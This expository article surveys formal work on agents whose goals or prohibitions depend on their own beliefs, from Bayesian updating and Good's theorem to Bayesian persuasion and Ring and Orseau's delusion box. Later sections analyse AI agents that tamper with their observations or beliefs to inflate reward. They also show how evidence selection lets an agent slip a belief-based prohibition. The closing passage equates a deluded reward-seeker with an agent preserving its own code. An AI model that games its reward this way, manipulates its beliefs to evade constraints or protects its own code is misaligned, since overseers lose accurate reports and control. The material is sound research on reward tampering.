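# Agents whose goals or prohibitions depend on their own beliefs, and when they gain by manipulating those beliefs

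## What it means for a goal or a prohibition to depend on beliefs

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between acts based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. In the textbook case, the agent's wants concern the world. A farmer wants a dry harvest, and her beliefs about the weather matter only because they help her pick the day. Other agents have goals or prohibitions that depend on their own beliefs. A surveying robot may earn its reward for being sure where it is, and a trader may face a law against knowingly selling dangerous goods. A change in such an agent's beliefs can change how well it does, or what it may do, even if nothing else in the world changes. The formal work on when such an agent gains by influencing its beliefs comes from economics, philosophy and computer science, and nearly all of it uses the same few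 definitions.

### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. First, if a set of possibilities covers every case and no two of them can both be true, an agent's credences in them at any one time should be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the agent should use Bayesian updating, which means setting its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

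Suppose a delivery robot has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that it is in the kitchen, the office and the store room, and only the store room has no window. If the robot sees a window, its credence in the store room falls to 0. It divides the other two credences by their sum, 0.8, to get 0.625 for the kitchen and 0.375 for the office. The ratio between these two stays the same because both rooms have windows. If the camera is unreliable, the robot instead multiplies each credence by the probability of getting such an image in that room, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

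One traditional defence of these norms appeals to betting. Take an agent with a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial, and suppose it will buy bets at the prices its credences suggest. It pays $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is false. It has now spent $105 to receive exactly $100. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the obvious worry, that a person who hates betting may be very confident of something and still refuse the ticket.)

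The $75 price is an expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the credence in winning it. Expected utility extends the idea from money to anything the agent cares about. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its credence that the act will lead to that outcome, then adds up the results. It picks the act with the highest total.

Many of the results concern agents that act repeatedly and never see the whole situation. The standard model for these agents is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), which Molloy (2026) defines compactly in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*. The world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent cannot see. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the act, and the agent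 receives a measurement that carries some information about the new state. The agent's belief state is its credence in each state, given everything it has done and observed. To update its belief state, the agent calculates how likely each new state is after its act, multiplies that by the probability of receiving the measurement in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. A policy assigns an act to every belief state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

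The belief state summarises the past well enough that mathematicians can treat it as the agent's position in a new problem, where each act moves the agent from one belief state to another. This makes the model a natural setting for asking whether some belief states are better to be in than others.

### Four roles for a belief

In an ordinary problem the belief is a guide to reaching a goal in the world. Reward depends on the true state and the act, and the agent, unable to see the state, ranks acts by their expected reward. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* writes this out for the general case: *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines the reward of act *a* under belief *b* as

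ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · r(s, a),

the reward of the act in each state *s*, weighted by the credence in that state. The formula is linear in the belief. Shift a credence of 0.1 from one state to another and the expected reward moves by the same amount, whatever the starting point. A comforting mistake earns nothing in this set-up. An agent that wrongly comes to believe it is in a good state will expect more, but it will collect whatever the true state pays.

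Other designers attach the reward to the belief itself. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) gives the example of active localisation, in which a robot moves to become less uncertain of its position and has no particular destination. Molloy allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of the belief, such as the distance between the agent's belief and a uniform one. With two possibilities, this reward is 0 at credences of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 at 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 at certainty, even if the agent is certain of the false possibility. Honest updating on a correct model prevents false certainty, but the reward formula does not. Negating the formula rewards uncertainty instead, which is useful in covert and privacy-preserving control. A goal of this kind is a belief-dependent objective, meaning that its value depends on the agent's belief state and not only on what happens.

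A belief can also determine whether an act is permitted. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin imagines a firm that is legally forbidden to knowingly sell hazardous goods. The law rules out certain sales depending on what the firm believes, but doesn't reward the firm for holding any belief. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, contains a similar clause. Its "hard constraints", which include a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, are meant chiefly for cases where Claude knows that an act falls under the ban or "thinks it quite likely", a threshold Anthropic doesn't quantify. Claude could therefore contribute to a pandemic unknowingly without violating them.

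Some engineered tests of this kind use numerical thresholds. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In simulations over 10,000 episodes, one guardrail whose estimates tended to be too high rejected almost every action, which led to few deaths and little reward. Its rejections depended on the estimated risk rather than the true risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system stayed silent. (The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and log-odds are their natural logarithm, so a rise from 1% to 2% is a rise of about 0.7.) In that design, the probability estimate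 comes from a predictor whose training gives it no stake in the outcome, and separate code takes the actions. In most of the cases relevant to this report, the same agent holds the beliefs and acts on them.

A threshold on credence can define a goal as well as a prohibition. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) describes an agent that monitors a museum and earns a reward whenever its highest credence about a visitor's location exceeds a set level. By contrast, when a threshold determines whether an act is permitted, crossing it earns nothing until the agent performs the act. A single problem can include both a goal and a prohibition that depend on belief. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023), one function of a robot's belief supplies the reward and another limits what the robot may plan.

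The timing of the test matters too. A prohibition can apply when the agent acts, forbidding an act if the agent's credence in harm is then above a threshold, or when it plans, forbidding a whole plan if the agent's present beliefs imply too high a chance of harm. Zhitnikov and Indelman's safety rule combines the two. The robot evaluates a plan in advance by checking the sequence of beliefs it may later hold. With high probability, every belief in that sequence must assign a high enough credence to the robot's being safe at that moment.

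In the remaining and least familiar role, a belief is the source of the goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions an agent that is supposed to learn whether its objective is to gather rocks or diamonds. If a wanted stone counts 1 and an unwanted one 0, an agent with a credence of 0.7 that the goal is diamonds values each diamond at 0.7 and each rock at 0.3. New evidence about what its user wants changes those values even if no stone has moved. If the user's wish is a settled fact that the agent cannot alter, the belief is again only a guide, and the wish is one more hidden part of the state. Problems arise if the agent's own actions help determine what it will later take its goal to be.

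### Observations are not beliefs

A goal defined on an agent's beliefs differs from one defined on its observations, because beliefs depend on the agent's past actions as well as on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Its latest image may then match that of an agent looking at real diamonds. In that case, a reward computed from the latest image would be the same for both agents, but a reward computed from their beliefs could differ, because the first agent can remember taping up the pictures.

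Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes the point with a film. Watching one changes what he sees and hears, but he knows that films are make-believe, so the film updates his picture of a fictional world and leaves his picture of the real one alone. He also cares whether his dogs are happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen, where he has no observation of them at all. Hibbard therefore has the agent first infer a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, and then compute utility from the model. If all that matters is one hidden yes-or-no fact *s*, a history *h* has the value

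u(h) = P(s true | h) · u(h, s true) + P(s false | h) · u(h, s false).

If the dogs' contentment is worth 1 and its absence 0, a history that makes it 90% probable that the dogs are content is worth 0.9, whatever the last image showed. Hibbard proposed valuing histories this way as a remedy for the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. He supported the proposal with worked examples rather than a general proof.

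The two kinds of goal are closely related. A belief state holds no more information than the history it summarises, so, as Everitt and colleagues observe, a reward defined on the complete history can capture any task that a reward on beliefs can. But a belief also depends on the model that produced it. One predictive model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses only the raw numbers would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the world is the same. Defining the goal on beliefs instead of observations therefore removes one easy way to gain reward, but the agent may now be able to gain it by manipulating the model.

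### Three ways to change one's own beliefs

Evidence selection means choosing which true evidence to gather or avoid, and then updating on it correctly. Rabin calls the resulting slant a selection bias rather than a statistical bias, because the agent makes no error in reasoning from the evidence it has. The evidence can also come from the agent's own thinking. In Rabin's model, the cost of a signal can represent the effort of thinking through a moral question as well as the price of a book or a phone call.

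Observation tampering means changing how the agent's inputs relate to the world. Some changes of this kind are harmless, and Everitt and colleagues count only those beyond the intended range as tampering. A robot can turn its head without tampering, but a self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Tampering does not automatically produce a false belief, since a car that knows about the bug and updates correctly will ignore the GPS reading. But it will have lost a source of information, and an agent that would rather not know something might count that as a gain.

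An agent tampers with its beliefs when it bypasses its inputs and changes its memory, its world model or its later credences by some means other than honest evidence. For example, it might delete the record of a failed test or alter the model that turns readings into predictions. Further training on honest data can also change a predictive model, but this isn't tampering.

### Two managers and a batch of goods

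We will use a small example to compare the results. A manager must decide whether to release a batch of goods that may be contaminated. Releasing it is worth 1 to her, but releasing a contaminated batch does harm of 5 on the same scale. Holding the batch back is worth 0 and does no harm. Her credence that the batch is contaminated is *q*.

One manager weighs the harm. Her expected utility from release is 1 − 5*q*, which is at least 0 when *q* is at most 0.2, so she releases the batch then and holds it otherwise. The other manager gives the harm no weight. She wants the utility of 1 that release brings, but a prohibition judged at the time of action bars her from releasing when *q* is above 0.2.

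| Credence in contamination | Value of release to the manager who weighs harm | Value of release to the manager under the rule | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | release |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | release |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | release |
| 0.4 | −1 | forbidden | hold |
| 1 | −4 | forbidden | hold |

(At exactly 0.2 the manager who weighs the harm is indifferent, and the example assumes that she releases.)

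This structure comes from a working paper by Rabin, whose *Publications* page now lists it as forthcoming in the *European Economic Review*. Rabin's agent considers an activity that brings enjoyment *v*, between 0 and 1, and may do harm of 1. Dividing the manager's figures by 5 gives *v* = 0.2. Rabin proves that an agent who weighs the harm and an agent who follows a threshold rule will make the same choice at every possible credence exactly when the threshold equals *v*. In that case, an outsider who knew what a manager believed and watched what she did could not tell which kind of agent she was.

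The value columns still differ. As *q* rises towards 0.2, release gradually loses value for the manager who weighs the harm, but for the manager under the rule it keeps its full value up to the threshold, and then she loses the option. Some of the mathematics of belief-dependent rewards does not cover such jumps. Molloy's theorems, for instance, assume that a reward never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in belief.

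So far *q* has been fixed, but a manager can often influence it. She can choose which laboratory test to order, rig the sampling line so that only clean product reaches the laboratory, or destroy a report and arrange to forget it. If they had to decide at once, both managers would hold the batch at a starting credence of 0.4 and release it at 0.1. Do they still act alike when they can influence what they will believe by the time they decide?

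## How far an agent can steer its beliefs by choosing its evidence

The manager under the rule starts with a credence of 0.4 that the batch is contaminated. She wants to release it, so she would like that credence to fall to 0.2. If she limits herself to evidence selection, can she pick a test that she expects to lower her credence?

An agent can't expect any test to raise or lower her credence on average. Before the result comes in, the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her present credence. This is called conservation of expected evidence.

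### Why the average stays put

Let *h* be any claim, and let *e* range over the possible results of a test, exactly one of which will occur. Then

Σₑ P(e) · P(h | e) = Σₑ P(h and e)

Σₑ P(h and e) = P(h).

The top line follows from the definition of conditional probability. The bottom line adds up all the ways in which *h* can be true.

Suppose the test flags 90% of contaminated batches and 20% of clean ones. The manager expects a flag with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and a flag would raise her credence to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. A clear result has probability 0.52 and would lower it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.077. Her expected credence after the test is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077, which comes to 0.4, the same as her credence before it.

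She might look for a test that rarely gives bad news. A test that flags 10% of contaminated batches and no clean ones will come back clear 96% of the time. But a clear result lowers her credence in contamination only from 0.4 to 0.375, while a flag raises it to 1. Making a clear result more likely reduces how far it can lower her credence.

All this concerns the manager's own expectations. A colleague whose credence in contamination is 0.1 thinks the better test is much less likely to raise a flag (0.27) than she does, and so expects her credence to fall to about 0.26 on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start with different credences, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's opinion closer to his own starting point. So someone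 can expect to steer another person with honest evidence if he thinks that person is wrong to begin with.

### Choosing the spread, and the shape of the value curve

The average is fixed, but the spread around it is not. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that the average is the only restriction. For any finite set of later credences whose weighted average equals the present one, some possible experiment produces exactly those credences with those probabilities. (Whether a laboratory sells that experiment is another matter.)

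The spread of credences an agent wants from a test depends on how its payoff varies with its credence. This can be shown on a graph with credence on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the payoff the agent can expect if it has to act on that credence. A straight line joins the points on the curve for the two credences a test might produce. The height of that line at the present credence is the average payoff with the test, and the height of the curve there is the payoff without it. The agent therefore wants evidence if the curve is convex (below every such line), avoids it if the curve is concave (above every such line), and is indifferent if the curve is straight.

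The table gives the average payoff for three curves and three tests, always from a starting credence of 0.3. The partial test leaves the agent with a credence of 0 (probability 0.4) or 0.5 (probability 0.6). The conclusive test leaves it with a credence of 0 or 1.

| Payoff at credence *p* | No test | Partial test | Conclusive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2*p* − 1)², convex | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 − (2*p* − 1)², concave | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0 |
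| 1 if *p* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A robot with the convex payoff wants to be certain, and one with the concave payoff wants to stay unsure. A robot with the step payoff prefers some evidence to none but doesn't want all of it. If its credence were already above 0.5, a test couldn't help it and might make it worse off.

An agent that cares only about results in the world always has a convex curve. Each act's expected payoff changes linearly with the credence, and the agent picks the best act, so its curve follows the highest of several straight lines. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives an example with two possible states. If *p* is the probability of the second state, the useful acts have expected payoffs of 3(1 − *p*), 2 and 2.5*p*. The safe act, whose payoff is always 2, is best when *p* is between 1/3 and 4/5.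 Starting from *p* = 0.5, a test that could move the agent only to 0.4 or 0.6 is worthless, because the agent would choose the safe act either way. A conclusive test would raise its average payoff to 2.75, a gain of 0.75.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to a decision problem makes all information at least as valuable as before, from every starting credence, exactly when the new curve minus the old one is convex. In one example, a doctor can put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any news helps her. If she can also prescribe rehabilitating exercises, small pieces of news become worthless, because the exercises are the best choice over a whole range of middling credences. Taking acts away never makes information more valuable in this sense, except in trivial cases where the acts removed, or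 all those left, were not worth choosing. This result is about acts removed at every credence. A prohibition judged at the time of action removes an act only at some credences, and the resulting curve need not be convex.

### Good's theorem

The ordinary decision-maker's convex curve is the geometric form of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts, and it expects to do better unless a single act would be best whatever it observed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

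The example of the manager who weighs the harm shows how the proof works. At a credence of 0.4, release is worth −1 to her and holding is worth 0, so without a test she holds. The better of the two laboratory tests splits the −1 into two parts. Cases with a flag contribute 0.48 × (1 − 5 × 0.75) = −1.32, and cases with a clear result contribute 0.52 × (1 − 5 × 0.077) = 0.32. Without the test she must take both parts or neither, but with it she can hold after a flag and release after a clear result, which is worth 0 + 0.32 = 0.32. The whole proof is that choosing the best act for each result and then adding the values can't give less than adding the values first and choosing one act for all results.

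It needs several premises, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, and Torsell between them bring out:

- The observation costs nothing, in time and lost opportunities as well as in money.
- Observing does not change the facts on which success depends. Opening the crates to take a sample must not contaminate the goods.
- Payoffs depend on the act and the state of the world, so a credence is neither pleasant nor painful in itself.
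- The agent has the same acts to choose from after the observation as before it.
- The agent maximises expected utility and uses Bayesian updating, and it knows beforehand that it will do both.
- The possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, so that exactly one of them is true.

Above all, the agent must be able to ignore what it learns. De Lara and Gossner's agent with the safe act can carry on as if there had been no test, and so can the manager who weighs the harm. The manager under the rule can't, because if a test moves her belief from 0.1 to 0.3, the rule forbids her to release the batch, however little she cares about the result. Free information can therefore have a negative value for her.

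Nobody disputes that the conclusion of Good's theorem follows from its premises. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to an agent whose observation shifts its credences without making it certain of anything. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false and re-examines the proof's assumptions.

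### Prosecutor and judge

The partial test in the table comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example. A judge must convict or acquit, and gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. She therefore convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and is assumed to convict because the prosecutor prefers it.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Both begin with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome.

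If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so when the evidence points to guilt, her credence in guilt is 30/60, or 0.5, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

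No investigation can do better for him. If a share *x* of the cases ends with a credence of at least 0.5, the average credence is at least 0.5*x*. The average has to be 0.3, so *x* can't exceed 0.6. The judge doesn't benefit from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone.

Suppose the prosecutor and the judge are the same person. She wants a conviction, but her conscience forbids her to convict unless her credence in guilt is at least 0.5, and she decides what to investigate. She can order the same investigation and convict 60% of the time without anyone deceiving her. Designing the investigation herself makes no difference, because the judge in the original story already knew how the prosecutor had designed it and why. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection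 between their problem and models of people who have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what to find out.

The model fits the single agent better than the original pair in one respect. Kamenica and Gentzkow have to assume that the prosecutor doesn't hide an awkward result, but the single agent can't help knowing what she has read. She also needs no willpower to stop looking, because more evidence can't help her. Either she has found evidence of guilt and is already allowed to do what she wanted, or she is certain of innocence.

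The combination works only because the judge's standard limits what she may do. If she also cared about avoiding wrongful convictions, as the original judge does, she would take that into account when choosing the investigation, and might choose one that reveals the full truth. The manager under the rule has the same kind of step, except that the permitted side is below 0.2 instead of above 0.5.

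People seem to search in roughly this way. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) studied decision-makers who want to act selfishly but also to think well of themselves. Their subjects were more likely to keep gathering information when the evidence so far suggested that the selfish act would harm others than when it suggested that the act was harmless. An earlier version of the paper used techniques from the persuasion literature and found that this habit may even improve social welfare.

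### Foregone conclusions

An agent can improve its chances of reaching a desired belief by searching until the news is good, but the fixed average still limits those chances. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, discusses someone who wants a credence of at least 0.9 that he is popular, and who keeps inquiring until he gets there. By the same arithmetic as in the prosecutor's case, if he starts at 0.5, his probability of reaching 0.9 is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, however long he continues.

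Salow also describes a case in which the inquirer is certain to reach his stopping point. A coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and he tosses it until heads outnumber tails, which is bound to happen eventually. He still can't guarantee himself evidence of bias, because a long sequence can favour the fair coin. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, 50 heads and 49 tails are about six times likelier from the fair coin, whereas stopping after a single head favours bias by a factor of only 1.2. The rare strong evidence that the coin is fair balances the frequent weak evidence that it is biased.

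The standard assumptions prevent an agent from reasoning to a foregone conclusion, but Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in a 1996 paper, which Salow cites, that an agent may be able to do so in models that relax them. One such assumption is countable additivity, which lets an agent add up the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities. Some theorists accept only finite sums.

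A lottery over all the whole numbers shows what can then go wrong. The lottery draws two numbers, *m* and *n*, with every number equally likely, so each has probability 0. By symmetry, the agent can have a credence of 0.5 that *n* is larger. Then it looks at *m*. Whatever *m* is, only finitely many numbers are no larger than it, and their probabilities add up to 0, so the agent becomes certain that *n* is larger. If it had looked at *n* first, it would have become certain that *m* is larger. The two-line proof fails here because it requires infinitely many zeros to add up to 0.5.

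*Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein 2001) treats a case of this sort as a paradox to resolve. The case has little bearing on the manager either way, because the trick is impossible with a laboratory report that has finitely many possible results.

### Agents unsure what their evidence is

Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the agent can expect it to increase her evidence's support for the claim. He excludes plans that rely on faulty reasoning or on forgetting, and cases where the agent's own choice is evidence, as when a decision to smoke bears on whether she will get lung cancer. Salow thinks that reading only books by believers, which the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested as a way to acquire a belief in God, is not a biased inquiry in this sense. A reader who knows that a book is one-sided already expects impressive arguments, so her confidence should fall if they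 turn out weaker than she expected. Likewise, if you ask a friend to speak up only if you are popular, you can infer from his silence that you aren't.

The two-line proof assumes that the possible results form a partition and that the agent can tell which of them she has received. Salow calls the underlying assumption the access principle, which says that your evidence always entails what is and what is not part of it. Many philosophers, known as externalists, deny this. They hold that seeing a red wall in good light gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under a red lamp gives you evidence only that it looks red, and that in the second case you can't tell that you have less evidence.

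If they are right, you can exploit the difference. You could start with a credence of 0.5 that you are popular, and ask a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if you are and to shine a red lamp on it if you aren't. When you look at the wall, you become certain that you are popular if you are, and you learn nothing and stay at 0.5 if you aren't. Your expected credence after looking is therefore 0.75.

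Salow even describes a setup that is sure to raise your confidence that you are popular, whether or not you are. This time, if you are popular, your friend arranges a red wall and a real bird call. If you aren't, he tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the red wall with a white one under a red lamp or the bird call with a bird flute. When both are real, your credence goes to 1. When the wall is fake, you have still heard a real bird, which rules out the flute and so half of the ways of being unpopular. Your credence then rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. It rises by the same amount when the bird call is fake.

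Salow finds this absurd, and concludes that the externalists have misdescribed the evidence. He also proves that biased inquiry is impossible if the access principle holds, assuming that there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence and that the agent forgets nothing and has no doubt about what the evidence supports. Any failure of the principle can be used to construct a biased inquiry.

Salow admits that the argument can be reversed, and Das reverses it in *The Value of Biased Information*. Das holds that evidence can be about the external world and that agents should update on it in the Bayesian way. He concludes that some rational inquiries are biased, and accepts the consequence that free information is sometimes worth refusing. In his example, an agent is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. Looking at it and smelling it will raise her confidence to either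 100% or about 99.5%.

Others would keep the externalist account of evidence and deny that the agent should become more confident, since she may not know that she has received any evidence. Salow designed the guaranteed case to answer this reply. In that case the agent knows in advance that her evidence will favour her popularity, and it is hard to see why she should refuse to follow it. He makes the same complaint about replacing Bayesian updating with some other rule, which would block the trick only by sometimes forbidding her to become more confident when she is certain that her evidence has grown stronger. But the access principle also faces an objection. If rational people can be wrong about anything in the world around them, and only truths count as evidence, then a rational person can mistake a falsehood for part of her evidence. Salow credits this argument to Brian Weatherson and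 concedes that it may be the best reason to reject the principle.

Ahmed and Salow connect the dispute to Good's theorem with an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. At a glance, you can place the hand only to within one position either side. A ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the "even" ticket and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the "odd" ticket and lose. You can foresee this, so you should refuse a free look. Ahmed and Salow don't insist that this account of a glance is right, but they argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on such a disputed question about perception.

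In the partially observed Markov decision processes that engineers use, the possible measurements exclude one another and the agent updates on exactly the one it receives, so the access principle holds by construction. If such an agent updates correctly on a correct model, it can choose the spread of its later credences, but it can't expect to shift their average.

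## The delusion box and goals defined on observations

An agent that only selects evidence cannot choose the results. The manager can choose which laboratory test to order, but she can choose its result only if she rigs the sampling line. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an extreme version of such tampering. They gave four ideal agents a device for rewriting their own observations, the delusion box, and asked which of them would use it.

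### The agent and the box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In this model, an environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations. The agent starts with some credence in every such program, and AIXI favours short ones by giving a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation, the agent discards every program that would have returned a different one. Ring and Orseau write ρ(h) for the total starting weight of the programs that remain after a history *h* of actions and observations.

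A utility function *u* assigns a value to every history, and a horizon function *w* sets how much the utility of a future step counts now. Two equations then give the value *v* of taking action *a* after history *h*, and the value of the history itself:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha).

The top line averages over the possible next observations *o*, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The bottom line adds the utility of the current step to the value of the best next action. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it maximizes expected utility over future steps. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but Ring and Orseau accept this because they want to know what each goal leads to when the agent always finds the best strategy.

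The environment has two parts, an inner environment and the delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. Each action also has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box to run on the next observation. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, and the agent can keep acting there while the box runs.

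Using the box is observation tampering, and it need not deceive the agent, whose history includes the programs it has sent.

The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of the observation | equal for every step up to a fixed horizon |
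| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet a set test, otherwise 0 | halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | equal for every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | falls entirely on one step, a fixed distance ahead |

### Goals the agent can observe being met

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible. It may not be sure that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau work out how confident it has to be. Let P(DB) be its credence that there is a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P(DB) per step, which assumes that the agent gets nothing if the box turns out not to exist. Leaving it alone is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)),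 which assumes that the agent gets the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB),

which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At a credence of 0.7, trying the box is worth at least 0.7, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The threshold falls to 0.5 for an agent that expects no reward without the box, and rises to about 0.91 for one already earning 0.9. Both assumptions count against the box, so the agent may well use it at a lower credence. If a failed attempt did not reduce the agent's reward, and ordinary rewards averaged 0.5 with or without a box, any positive credence would be enough.

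A manager who earns a bonus for every clean laboratory report is in much the same position when she can rig the sampling line. (A rule about her credence is a different matter, since she remembers rigging it.)

For the goal-seeking agent, what matters is speed. Reaching the goal after *k* steps is worth 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would meet the test has length *m*, and that really achieving the goal takes *l* actions. Faking the observations is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ᵐ, and the honest route is worth at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent uses the box once

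P(DB) > 2^(m − l).

If three observations would meet the test and the real work takes ten actions, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. If faking saves one step, the threshold is one half. If it saves none, the threshold is 1, and the condition can't be met.

### Goals that depend on the agent's own probabilities

The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its next observation correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes before it has learned environment *q*, where ρ(*q*) is the environment's starting weight, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment is complicated and has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent makes about a thousand mistakes before learning it. But the environments that contain a box have a larger total weight. If that total is 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs only about twenty mistakes to become convinced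 that it has a box, while knowing little else about its world. It can then have the box show the same thing at every step and make no more mistakes.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many environments as it can, which means making ρ(h) small. Its own program for the box can't help, because every environment with a box would return that program's output, so seeing the output eliminates none of them. Observations from the inner environment can eliminate them, and Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box.

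Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, all with a box, which differ only in the three binary digits that the inner environment is about to display. If the prediction-seeker lets the digits through, it expects to guess 1.5 of them correctly. If it tells the box to show three zeros, it gets all three right. The knowledge-seeker would get a utility of −1 from three zeros, which rule out none of the eight environments, and −1/8 from the real digits, which rule out all but one.

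The reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents have goals that are functions of their observations. The goals of the prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker depend on the agents' own probabilities, so both are belief-dependent, but of these two only the prediction-seeker uses the box. Dependence on belief therefore isn't enough to produce self-delusion. An agent has a reason to use the box if observations it has written itself can score well under its goal. Such observations score well for the prediction-seeker, which wants to avoid surprises, but not for the knowledge-seeker, which wants to learn.

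The value curves used earlier to compare tests also help with other goals of this kind. Output that the agent wrote itself gives it no evidence about the inner environment, so its credence in any fixed fact there doesn't change. A robot that wants to be certain of its position (a convex payoff) therefore loses by using the box to block evidence, while one that wants to stay unsure (a concave payoff) gains.

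### What an agent does once it has the box

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's own program, so the agent can in effect die. In their simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. A reinforcement-learning agent with the delusion box then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact. Its utility function is then the same as that of an agent that cares only about preserving its own code, and the fully informed versions of the two agents behave identically.

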